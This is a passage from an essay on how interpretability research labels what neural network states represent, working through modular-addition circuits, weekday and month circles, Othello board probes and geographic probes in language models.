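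Landau and Keren argue that even perfect alignment would not determine what a network's states represent. They rely on Fodor's disjunction problem, the general form of the frog's "fly or bee" problem. A state that responds to dogs may also respond to badly lit horses, and to the patterns of reflected light that come between the animal and the camera. If another model responds in all the same ways, including the mistakes, the two will be perfectly aligned whichever of these things their states represent. We also can't use alignment to work out which responses are mistakes.

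This is a good argument against inferring a label from an alignment score. Convergence is still relevant to content, because agreement between models with very different inputs can rule out some candidates. If a model that takes only text shares the pattern, the pattern probably isn't specific to pixels or to one camera. But the remaining candidates include ordinary facts about dogs, the way people describe dogs, and any regularities the two training sets share. Landau and Keren therefore think the evidence so far supports only a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

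They recommend finding out what the states do for the model by tracing which components use them and how this helps with particular tasks. That is close to Shea's use condition, and it would distinguish many contents that alignment can't. The colour network that received only list numbers would still be a hard case. Its hidden states keep track of a position in a list, which helps it produce the output that its trainers called "red".

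## Addition on a circle in trained networks

Modular addition is a better case than colour spaces, because researchers have traced nearly the whole computation in some small networks, whereas they can seldom say what networks do with colour spaces. Modular addition is ordinary addition, except that the numbers wrap round at a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock the modulus is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1.

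### Adding by turning

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 113. Each number from 0 to 112 had its own input unit, which was on only when that number appeared. The input did not show that 6 follows 5, so the network could learn this only from the sums. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorised them, but it got nearly all the other sums right only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

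By then the network had placed the numbers on circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number n has an angle of k × n × 360/113 degrees. To add two numbers, the network finds the point whose angle is the sum of theirs, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For example, each hour on a 12-hour clock spans 30 degrees. If we measure angles from the point (1, 0), then 2 is at 60 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, 0.87), and 1 is at 30 degrees, with coordinates (0.87, 0.5). To add 2 and 1, we use the first identity to get the first coordinate of the sum, 0.5 × 0.87 − 0.87 × 0.5 = 0, and the second identity to get the second coordinate, 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1. The resulting point, (0, 1), is at 90 degrees, which is 3.

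The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but with 113 points on a circle, its neighbours score 0.998. The network separates them by adding the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each circle has the numbers in a different order, so only the right answer scores highly on all five. On the circle with frequency 14, for example, 0 lies between 8 and 105, because 14 × 8 is 112, one step short of a full turn.

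Wave patterns in a network's weights could be a by-product, so Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network uses them. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the network's output scores made its performance worse, but deleting any other frequency did not. Keeping only the components at these five frequencies reduced its loss, a measure of error, by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 hidden neurons with values from simple formulas in sines and cosines, and the accuracy did not change. These results are much better evidence of use than the colour studies offer, because they show that the network's answer depends on relations among the angles.

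### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some of the networks added angles, a method known as the clock. Others had the same kind of circles but used a different method, which Zhong and colleagues named the pizza.

A pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles, which usually gives a point inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 2 and 4 sum to 6, and so do 1 and 5. The midpoints of both pairs lie on the line through 3, the centre and 9. The midpoint of 8 and 10 is on the same line, and their sum, 18, wraps round to 6. Each answer has its own line through the centre, and the network finds the line closest to the midpoint.

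This method fails for opposite numbers. The midpoint of 0 and 6 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, though the sums are 6 and 8. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite. A pizza network's score for the right answer should therefore depend on how far apart the inputs are, whereas a clock network's score should not.

Zhong and colleagues found the first pattern in a network with fixed attention and the second in a standard transformer. Attention is the part of a transformer that can multiply its inputs together. When they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores, and the clock formula about 75%. A single circle gave only 32.8% accuracy, so this network also combines several circles.

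The fixed-attention network also contained three extra circles, arranged so that pairs nearly opposite on a main circle were close together. These extra circles did little, although they look like a remedy for the method's weakness. The three main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, and the extra three alone gave 16.7%. Someone who found the extra circles first could easily have mistaken them for the parts that did the addition.

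On Cummins's account of the adding machine, both kinds of network add, because their inputs and outputs match addition. Labelling their internal states requires knowing more about the steps in between. Both methods use the positions of two numbers to fix the position of their sum, so it is reasonable in either case to label the points on the circle as numbers modulo 59. In an ideal clock network, the state after the inputs combine is the same for every pair with the same sum, so "the sum" is a good label for it. In a pizza network, the midpoint also depends on the difference between the inputs, and it gives no information about the sum when the inputs are opposite each other on the circle. The state therefore has to share whatever structure the next step relies on, and that structure can differ between two networks that give identical answers.

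*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how changes to training settings kept producing different circuits, and proposes a single abstract algorithm behind them. A description that covers both the clock and the pizza may well be correct, but it would have to omit the differences between their intermediate states, so it couldn't justify detailed labels for those states.

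Networks that multiply show how much depends on how we label the inputs and outputs. Researchers had found a confusing mixture of frequencies in networks trained on modular multiplication, and concluded that the networks used a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that the frequencies looked confusing because the numbers had been taken in their usual order. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. We can multiply by adding the exponents: 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. If the numbers are arranged round a circle in that order, a network can multiply them by adding angles. It could use the same machinery as a network that adds modulo 6. Cummins's adding machine also multiplies if its numerals are read as powers of two, but for these networks multiplication is the intended reading.

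### Weekdays and months in language models

The networks discussed so far did only arithmetic. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for circles in models trained on ordinary text. They grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and plotted the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order, and so did the months. If we ignore the starting point and direction, there are 360 ways to order seven days around a circle and nearly 20 million ways to order twelve months, so calendar order is unlikely to be an accident.

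They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday sums correct | Month sums correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing a random day or month, which would give about 7 correct answers for days and 12 for months. Evidently a model can have the right structure and still be unable to use it for this task.

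For the other two models, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to map the activation at the day's name to a point on a circle. They then replaced that point with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and in Mistral the answer depended on the angle.

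The probe's fit is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers chose its targets by numbering the days, and even a linear probe can fit many different patterns when there are so few cases. The plots from the sparse autoencoders are better evidence, because nobody supplied the order of the days in advance.

The circle might represent time continuously, with Monday evening between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this: "very late on Monday" moved Monday's activation towards Tuesday's. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested the idea more strictly. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving the activation round the circle barely changed the hour that the model predicted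 for a train, while moving it in a direction off the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours. Labels such as "Monday evening" for the gaps between the days therefore look wrong, and seven separate elements describe the representation better than a continuous ring.

### Sums on a helix

A circle alone can't represent ordinary numbers, because they don't wrap round. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activations for 0 to 99 in three language models as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles. Their helix has four circles, on which positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle of period 10, for example, 7 and 17 share a position because they have the same last digit.

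To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation for one number in a sum with the fitted helix's point for another number. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the new answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied the whole activation. A polynomial curve with as many terms raised it by only 3.09, and a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no relevant effect. They conclude that the models add by a version of the clock method, but they could not isolate the step that combines the angles, so this part of the explanation is less secure than it is for Nanda and colleagues' network.

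In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out weekdays and months by ordinary addition, rather than by rotating the weekday and month circles. To find the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 into February.

Their best evidence comes from copying activations between prompts. When they copied the relevant part of the activation for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from the August question into an unrelated sum, it tended to output 14. They also found 28 neurons in one layer that take part in both ordinary sums and sums of months, weekdays and hours, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 rather than the 7 or 12 one might expect. The model's mistakes also fit this account, since it often gets "twenty months after October" wrong even though its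 internal state corresponds to the correct total, 30.

The month circle is still present at the word "August", and the model probably gets the month from there. But Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle of months where the model combines the two inputs, and one appeared only several layers later. So the model may use the individual states on the circle without using the angles between them, similar to how Artiga's cricket uses its ultrasound cell. Engels and colleagues' interventions don't rule this out, because swapping August's state for another month's would change the model's answer whether or not it uses the angles. The two groups studied different models, though, and Mistral might use its circles in another way.

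### Circles from word counts

If a model doesn't add by rotating the circle, the circle needs another explanation. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace it to how often words occur near each other. How often two months appear together in text, adjusted for how common each month is, depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so the adjusted rate is about the same for January and February as for June and July. Karkada and colleagues prove that if the rate depends only on the interval, a simple word-embedding model that learns only from such counts must arrange the months in a closed loop. The shape they derive for the loop closely matches both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a language model.

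In embeddings of moderate size, the circle survived even when they removed every sentence containing two months. They attribute this to the many other words whose frequency depends on the time of year, since the months' relations to those words preserve the pattern. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds a similar month circle in a small autoencoder, where "December" also helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to many other symmetries and recover the month circle as a special case.

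These results mean that finding a circle is poor evidence that a model calculates with it, and they may explain why GPT-2 has circles but can't do the sums. They don't show that the circles are about text instead of time, since writers mention January near February partly because the months are adjacent in the calendar.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, make a similar distinction for numbers. Patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 appear even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people favour even and round numbers. Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could identify a number's last digit. Their transformer scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An LSTM, an older type of network, stayed at chance even though its period-10 pattern was stronger.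 When they randomly replaced the numbers in the training text, keeping only their overall frequencies, the transformer still developed the periodic pattern, but the probe fell to chance.

### Seven points, and how many labels

Suppose we find seven internal states and know that they represent the days of the week, but not which is which. The number of labellings that fit equally well depends on which relations a labelling must preserve. To describe addition, we can number the days from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday).

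| Relations to preserve | How the count goes | Labellings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 | 5,040 |
| Which days are neighbours | Monday's label can go to any of 7 states and Tuesday's to either neighbour, which fixes the rest | 14 |
| Which day comes next | Monday's label can go to any of 7 states, which fixes the rest | 7 |
| Addition modulo 7 | Monday's label must stay and Tuesday's can go to any of 6 states, which fixes the rest | 6 |
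| Both "next day" and addition | Monday's label must stay, and "next day" fixes the rest | 1 |

Addition fixes Monday at 0, because 0 is the only number from 0 to 6 that gives itself when added to itself modulo 7. The six labellings come from multiplying every number by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, modulo 7. For instance, multiplying by 3 turns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 into 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4. The sum 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 3 + 6 = 2, which is also correct modulo 7. But this labelling does not preserve "next day", because it turns the consecutive days 0 and 1 into 0 and 3.

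For the same reason, addition modulo 113 is consistent with 112 labellings in Nanda and colleagues' network. This also explains why the network's five circles could have the numbers in five different orders. Each order comes from multiplying the numbers in their usual order by a fixed nonzero number modulo 113, which preserves addition.

The week has only one possible labelling if days are added to days, but people don't ordinarily add one day of the week to another. Engels and colleagues' prompts add a number of days to a day. If we move every day's label forward by one, "two days from Monday is Wednesday" becomes "two days from Tuesday is Thursday", which is still true. Zero is a number of days here, so it doesn't single out a day of the week. As long as the number words keep their meanings, this task leaves seven labellings, the same as for "next day".

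Whether the labelling is unique therefore depends on which relations the network uses. If it used only the closeness of neighbouring days, there would be 14 possible labellings, but if it used the direction of the week, there would be seven. The circle of months would leave 12 even with its direction fixed, but Llama's method for months may leave fewer. Llama treats August as 8, and ordinary addition has only one labelling once we know that the domain is numbers. Moving every month's label forward by one would make 14 stand for March, but the model converts 14 to February.

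### What makes one point Monday

For weekdays, structure alone allows seven labellings, and we can choose between them using the words in the model's input and output. The state we call Monday appears when the input contains the word "Monday". If researchers put that state into a question about two days later, it makes "Wednesday" more likely as the answer. If we moved every label forward by one day, we would have to say that the word "Monday" makes the model represent Tuesday, and that the model answers "Wednesday" when it has worked out Thursday. Every sum would still be right, so only the ordinary meanings of the words count against this labelling.

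Other words could also help identify the points on the circle. The theory of Karkada and colleagues treats all positions in a cycle alike, so the better it fits the months, the less we can tell from their circle which month is which. But December's link with "Christmas" sets it apart from June, and a model has probably learned similar links for the days. A structure that included the whole vocabulary would have far fewer symmetries than seven points on a circle. The real circle is also slightly uneven, so it might be possible to match it to a second, labelled circle with the same irregularities, as with the colours. Both approaches still need labels, either on the other words or on the second circle.

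In Nanda and colleagues' network, the input and output units have no meaning outside the training task. The researchers chose which unit would stand for 5. If they had multiplied every label by 3, at both the input and the output, the complete table of sums would have been the same, and the network could have had the same weights. Addition determines which unit stands for zero only if the inputs and outputs use matching labels. If we raise every input label by 1 and every output label by 2, then 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 3 + 4 = 7, which is also correct. Allowing separate labels for inputs and outputs raises the number of labellings that keep addition correct from 112 to 112 × 113, or 12,656.

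If we know which state represents Monday and which way the week runs around the weekday circle, we can use the circle to predict the labels of the other six states. We can then check those predictions against the words that produce each state.

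## The board in a network trained on Othello moves

Othello is a harder case for labelling than the weekday circle, which has only seven points and whose day names appear in the model's text. Researchers have found a representation of the whole game board inside a network whose training data contained no mention of a board.

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated legal games. It had to predict a legal next move, whether or not the move was good. The four central squares are filled at the start, so moves are played on the other 60, each of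 which had its own token. The input did not show which squares were adjacent, such as B4 and C4.

After training, the network's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation alone doesn't explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate on games with that opening was still only 0.02%.

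They then trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares to predict from a layer's activations whether the square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate across the layers.

| Probe | Trained network | Network with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| With one hidden layer | 1.7% | 25.4% |

To find out whether the network uses this information, the researchers altered its activations until the probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missed legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. For boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards can't have appeared in training, so memorised links between boards and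 moves are an unlikely explanation.

This is better evidence of use than steering with the "afraid" vector. Whether a player can move to a square depends on the discs in line with it, so the network's predictions were right only because it combined the altered square with the others correctly.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Li and colleagues concluded from the linear probes' poor results that the network stores the board in a non-linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tried linear probes on the same network with different labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move, and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent. The linear probes' best accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

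Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between the two labellings, because "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. But a linear probe can't make this conversion. Suppose an activation has the value m along one direction and t along another, where m is 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and t is 1 if it's black's turn and −1 if it's white's. The disc is black if m and t are equal, and white if they differ.

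A linear probe returns am + bt + c. Its outputs for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2c, and so do its outputs for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). So no choice of a, b and c gives both black cases a higher output than both white ones. On average over a game, about half the squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would therefore be right about 75% of the time, which is the accuracy the black-and-white linear probes achieved.

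A probe with a hidden layer can make the conversion, and it reached 98.7% accuracy with black and white. So "mine" and "theirs" fit better only if we have a reason to prefer linear mappings, and here there are some independent reasons. Nanda and colleagues found parts of the network's attention that draw only on the current player's moves, and others that draw only on the opponent's. They could also change the network's representation of a square by adding the linear probe's direction to the activations. When they flipped discs this way, the predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as with Li and colleagues' more complicated method.

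The rules of the game also give a reason to represent discs as "mine" and "theirs" rather than black and white. A legal move traps the opponent's discs between the player's own, whichever colour the player has. A network that works with "mine" and "theirs" can therefore use one rule on every turn, while one that works with colours needs two. Someone who labelled the direction for "mine" as "black" would be right only on black's turns. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white had seemed the obvious labels.

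The probes could still do well just because much of the board is easy to predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks this by calculating the score one could get by ignoring flips, so that every disc keeps its original colour. When discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs", a linear probe closes 92% of the gap between that score and a perfect one. This is a more demanding comparison than a network with random weights, because it isolates the part of the board that a list of moves doesn't show directly.

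### The layout of the squares

The probes' accuracy isn't evidence about how the squares are laid out. Each probe deals with one square, so if we shuffled the names of all 64, every probe would be exactly as accurate under its new name. The interventions do depend on the layout, because shuffling the squares would change which moves are legal.

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for structure that the separate probes miss. Their probe learns one vector for each square and one for each label (mine, theirs and empty), and combines a square's vector with a label's vector to test whether the square has that label. It reached 99% accuracy, and interventions based on it left almost no errors in the predicted moves, even when they changed several squares at once. A plot of the square vectors shows the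 rows and columns of the board.

The new probe needs only 57.5% as many parameters as the separate probes, but much of this saving doesn't depend on the board's layout. Each square has exactly one of three labels, so two directions per square are enough, and dropping the third would already reduce the separate probes to about 67% of their original size. The plot is more direct evidence that the network's states reflect the grid. Lee and colleagues still supplied the names of the squares by training the probe on boards with named squares.

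### Which corner is A1?

Suppose we had only the lists of moves, with an arbitrary symbol for each square, and had worked out that they describe Othello. We would then want to know which square each symbol stands for. Li and colleagues use letters for rows and numbers for columns. With black moving first, their four opening moves imply that black starts on D4 and E5, and white on D5 and E4.

Like the rat's arena, the square board has eight automorphisms, but only the identity, the half turn and the reflections in the two diagonals preserve this starting position. The other four swap the black and white discs. The rules treat all directions alike, so each automorphism that preserves the start turns every legal game into a legal game.

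We can check this on the opening moves, C5, D6, E3 and F4. The last row shows a quarter turn for comparison.

| Symmetry | C5 becomes | D6 becomes | E3 becomes | F4 becomes | A1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | C5 | D6 | E3 | F4 | A1 |
| Half turn | F4 | E3 | D6 | C5 | H8 |
| Reflection in the diagonal from A1 to H8 | E3 | F4 | C5 | D6 | A1 |
| Reflection in the diagonal from A8 to H1 | D6 | C5 | F4 | E3 | H8 |
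| Quarter turn (fails) | E6 | F5 | C4 | D3 | A8 |

The first four rows contain the same four opening moves in different orders, but the quarter turn produces four moves that black can't make. The legal games are therefore consistent with four ways of placing the names on the board. They narrow A1 down to the two corners on the same diagonal as black's first two discs, but can't distinguish it from H8. Most squares have four possible positions. C5, for instance, could be any of the four opening squares. The symmetries divide the 60 playable squares into 18 groups of interchangeable squares, 12 with four squares and 6 with two.

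The lists don't determine the colours either. They distinguish the player who moves first from the one who moves second, but calling the first player white would fit them as well as calling that player black. Including the choice of colours, there are eight labellings. "Mine" and "theirs" can't be swapped in this way, because the rules give them different roles.

A small irregularity in the data would be enough to choose between the four placements. Li and colleagues happened to create one when they removed every game that opened with C5. Only the identity leaves C5 where it is, so anyone who knew that the missing opening was C5 could name every square. Games between people might also contain such an irregularity if players habitually favour one opening, but somebody would still have to know the name of the favoured move.

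In practice, the squares' names came from Li and colleagues' list of tokens, in which A4 was fourth. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts this convention and the rule for updating the board after each move among the "bridge principles" that connect the network with the game. As with the number labels in modular addition, rotating both the tokens and the probes' labels by 180 degrees would have changed none of the results.

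In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a copy with the same rules but shuffled tokens. The directions for the same square in the two games looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03. After a single rotation of the activation space in each layer, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions after the same treatment. The network had evidently learned much the same structure for both games. But Chawla and colleagues relied on known pairs of squares to find the rotation, as Laakso and Cottrell relied on known pairs of samples to compare their colour networks.

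The update rule matters as well. In another of their variants, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour. Many lists of moves are legal under both this rule and the usual one but lead to different boards. So even if every square is correctly named, a list of moves doesn't determine whose disc is on D5 unless the rules are also specified.

### Matching boards across models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Llama 2. With the full set of random games, all seven chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. They then looked for mappings between the models' activations, including by unsupervised matching. After this matching, similarity between pairs of models ranged from 72.6% to 97.2% for random games.

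The matching is weaker evidence about the board than these scores suggest. For this test, Yuan and Søgaard used models trained on only 20,000 games. Those they compared still chose illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time on random games, so the models had not yet learned the rules accurately. Yuan and Søgaard also matched the models with one another, not with a labelled board.

If the games are random, no method of matching can completely identify the right positions on a board from moves alone, because the board fits the games equally well after a half turn. Yuan and Søgaard claim that a model trained only on moves can identify these positions, but it is easier to defend the claim that the model learns which squares are neighbours. In the examples they show, the square whose vector is closest to that of the model's preferred move is next to it on the board. A network can learn that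 two squares are neighbours even if nothing in the games determines which corner they are near.

### Enough of the board to find a legal move

If a network represents the board, one might expect it to treat two lists of moves alike whenever they lead to the same position. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained five kinds of network to predict Othello moves, then trained each further on 100 small sets of examples. In each set, they randomly labelled every board 0 or 1, and the network had to learn the labels from lists of moves. They then examined its predictions for new lists.

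One score measures how consistently a network gives the same answer for lists of moves that lead to the same board, and the other measures how well it separates lists that lead to different boards. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.703 and 0.624 respectively. A transformer that had never been trained on Othello scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning to predict moves had not made the network rely more on the board when generalising.

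Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves. In all five kinds of network, different boards with the same legal moves got more similar answers than boards with different legal moves. The researchers also trained a network to output the entire board. It often got squares wrong, but the board it produced frequently had the same legal moves as the real one.

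For Othello, the test used only openings of up to ten moves, and answers assigned to boards at random are an odd thing to learn. However, networks with better scores also did better at sensible new tasks, such as saying which colour had more discs, so the scores aren't just a product of the random answers. The test also can't help us choose labels for squares or colours, because it depends only on whether two boards are identical, and renaming the squares or replacing black and white with "mine" and "theirs" doesn't change that.

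These results are compatible with the successful interventions, because those measured only changes in the legal next moves. A disc that makes no difference to the next move could not have affected the result, so the interventions don't show that the network uses it. The network may not need to, because a transformer has access to the whole list of moves on every turn and can compute a disc's colour when it becomes relevant.

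Nanda and colleagues found signs of a similar shortcut in Li and colleagues' network. From about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Few squares are empty by then, and most of them may be legal moves, so the network may not need the colour of every disc. But changing the network's representation of the board in these later positions still changed the predicted moves as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors against 1.988 without the intervention. The network seems to have more than one way to find a legal move, and at least one of them uses the board.

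"Mine at C5" is therefore a well-supported label for a direction when that disc affects which moves are legal. When it doesn't, the probe can still decode the disc's state, but the evidence so far shows only that the activations contain this information.

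## Cities and capitals in language models trained on text

The Othello network was trained on lists of moves, which contain nearly everything there is to know about a game. Language models are trained on text, but most of what people write about isn't text. If a model trained only on text has states arranged like a map of the world, those states might represent places or patterns in how people use place names.

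### The octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text can't learn what words mean. Williams retells their thought experiment. Two English speakers live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus finds the cable and listens in. It knows no English, but it is good at noticing statistical patterns and can eventually predict how each person would answer the other. It then breaks the cable and sends the replies itself. They may look sensible, but the octopus has never come across a coconut and has no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with one.

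Bender and Koller's argument is about understanding, but it also casts doubt on whether the states of a text-only model can represent coconuts. The argument is most persuasive if representation requires causal contact. Anders Søgaard replied in 2023 that shared structure could ground the meanings of words instead. If the relations among a model's word vectors match the relations among the things those words refer to, Bender and Koller's octopus might learn the meanings from the messages alone.

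For this to work, text has to reflect some of the world's structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, suggest that it does, approximately and in some areas, because people often mention related things together. "Left" tends to occur near "right", for instance, and "east" near "west". But they point out that indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, so something besides the relations among words has to determine which network fits our world.

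### A map in the activations

Søgaard also co-authored *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which looked for the positions of 3,527 cities in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 and found only limited geographical information. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark studied much larger models, chiefly Meta's Llama 2. They collected names of places in the world, the United States and New York City, with their coordinates. They also collected names of historical figures with dates of death, titles of songs, films and books with release dates, and newspaper headlines with publication dates.

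They ran each name through the model, recorded the activation at its last token, and trained a linear probe to predict the coordinates or the date. They trained only the probes, though Williams describes them as training the language models too. The table gives their results for the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters. "Variation explained" is the share of the variation in coordinates or dates that the probe accounts for, measured on names it wasn't trained on. The error is the share of names whose predictions land closer to a given name's true coordinates or date than that name's own prediction does, so random guessing gives 0.5.

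| Names | Number | Variation explained | Error | Error with a whole country, state, borough or period held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 91% | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 86% | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 36% | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 84% | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 89% | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 75% | 0.182 | 0.200 |

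Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a model could get a high score, like the 91% for world places, without representing locations at all. It might just have a separate direction for each country, which the probe could multiply by that country's average latitude. For example, Marseille is at 43 degrees north, Paris at 49, Kraków at 50, Gdańsk at 54, Nairobi at −1 and Mombasa at −4. A probe with access only to each city's country could predict 46 for both French cities, 52 for both Polish ones and −2.5 for both Kenyan ones. These predictions would account for 99% of the variation in latitude, even though the probe couldn't distinguish Paris from Marseille.

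The last column of the table shows a test of this explanation. When the researchers left a whole country out of the probe's training data, the error for places in that country more than doubled, but the probe still did far better than chance. It tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right place. The researchers took this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They admitted that features for regions that cross national borders could produce the same result.

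The conversion introduces the labels. Distances between cities are irregular, so an accurate set of distances probably has only the trivial automorphism and could in principle be used to match each state to its city. But reflecting a map so that north becomes south leaves every distance unchanged. The probe's output counts as "latitude", with north positive, because the researchers trained it on coordinates that follow this convention.

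Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons with weights similar to the probes' directions. When they fixed one "time neuron" at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a song, film or book was written. Intervening on a neuron gives better evidence that the model uses it than a probe's accuracy does, but the results don't always support the neuron's label. When they switched off one "space neuron" in a smaller Llama 2 model, the predictions that worsened most were mainly of climate categories, in sentences about places with tropical or very wet weather. "Climate" would be at least as good a label for that neuron as "location".

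Statistical associations can produce a map of places, although Goldstein and Levinstein take the clear layout of places in Llama 2 to suggest that its representations go beyond "mere statistical associations". Earlier researchers had recovered the rough relative positions of cities from how often their names occur together. In 2012 Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth, so a map-like arrangement can come from text about a fictional place.

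### From Poland to Warsaw

Countries and capitals let us examine more closely whether a model uses the relations among its internal states. Even simple word vectors have a suggestive pattern. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), subtracting the vector for "France" from that for "Paris" and adding that for "Italy" gives a vector close to the one for "Rome".

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for a similar step inside GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019. In one example, they gave it a question about one country's capital with the answer, then asked for the capital of Poland. They converted the activations at each layer into words to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. The leading word was "Poland" for several layers, then abruptly became "Warsaw".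 This happened when the feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token separately, added a certain vector to the activation.

They then tested whether this vector works for other countries. They gave the model nonsense prompts that repeated three random words and a country's name, such as "table mug free China". The model normally responds to these prompts by predicting the country again. When they replaced the feed-forward outputs of the last few layers with the vector from the Poland question, the model's top prediction became "Beijing".

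The intervention often failed, however. The correct capital became the top-ranked word in only 21.3% of cases, although its average rank rose from about tenth to about third. The intervention had no real effect in about 37% of cases. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had only weak associations for countries mentioned less often. Occasionally the vector led to the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Results for capitals were much weaker in GPT-J, a larger model. The mechanism also didn't appear in tasks where several items can share an answer, such as giving a person's nationality.

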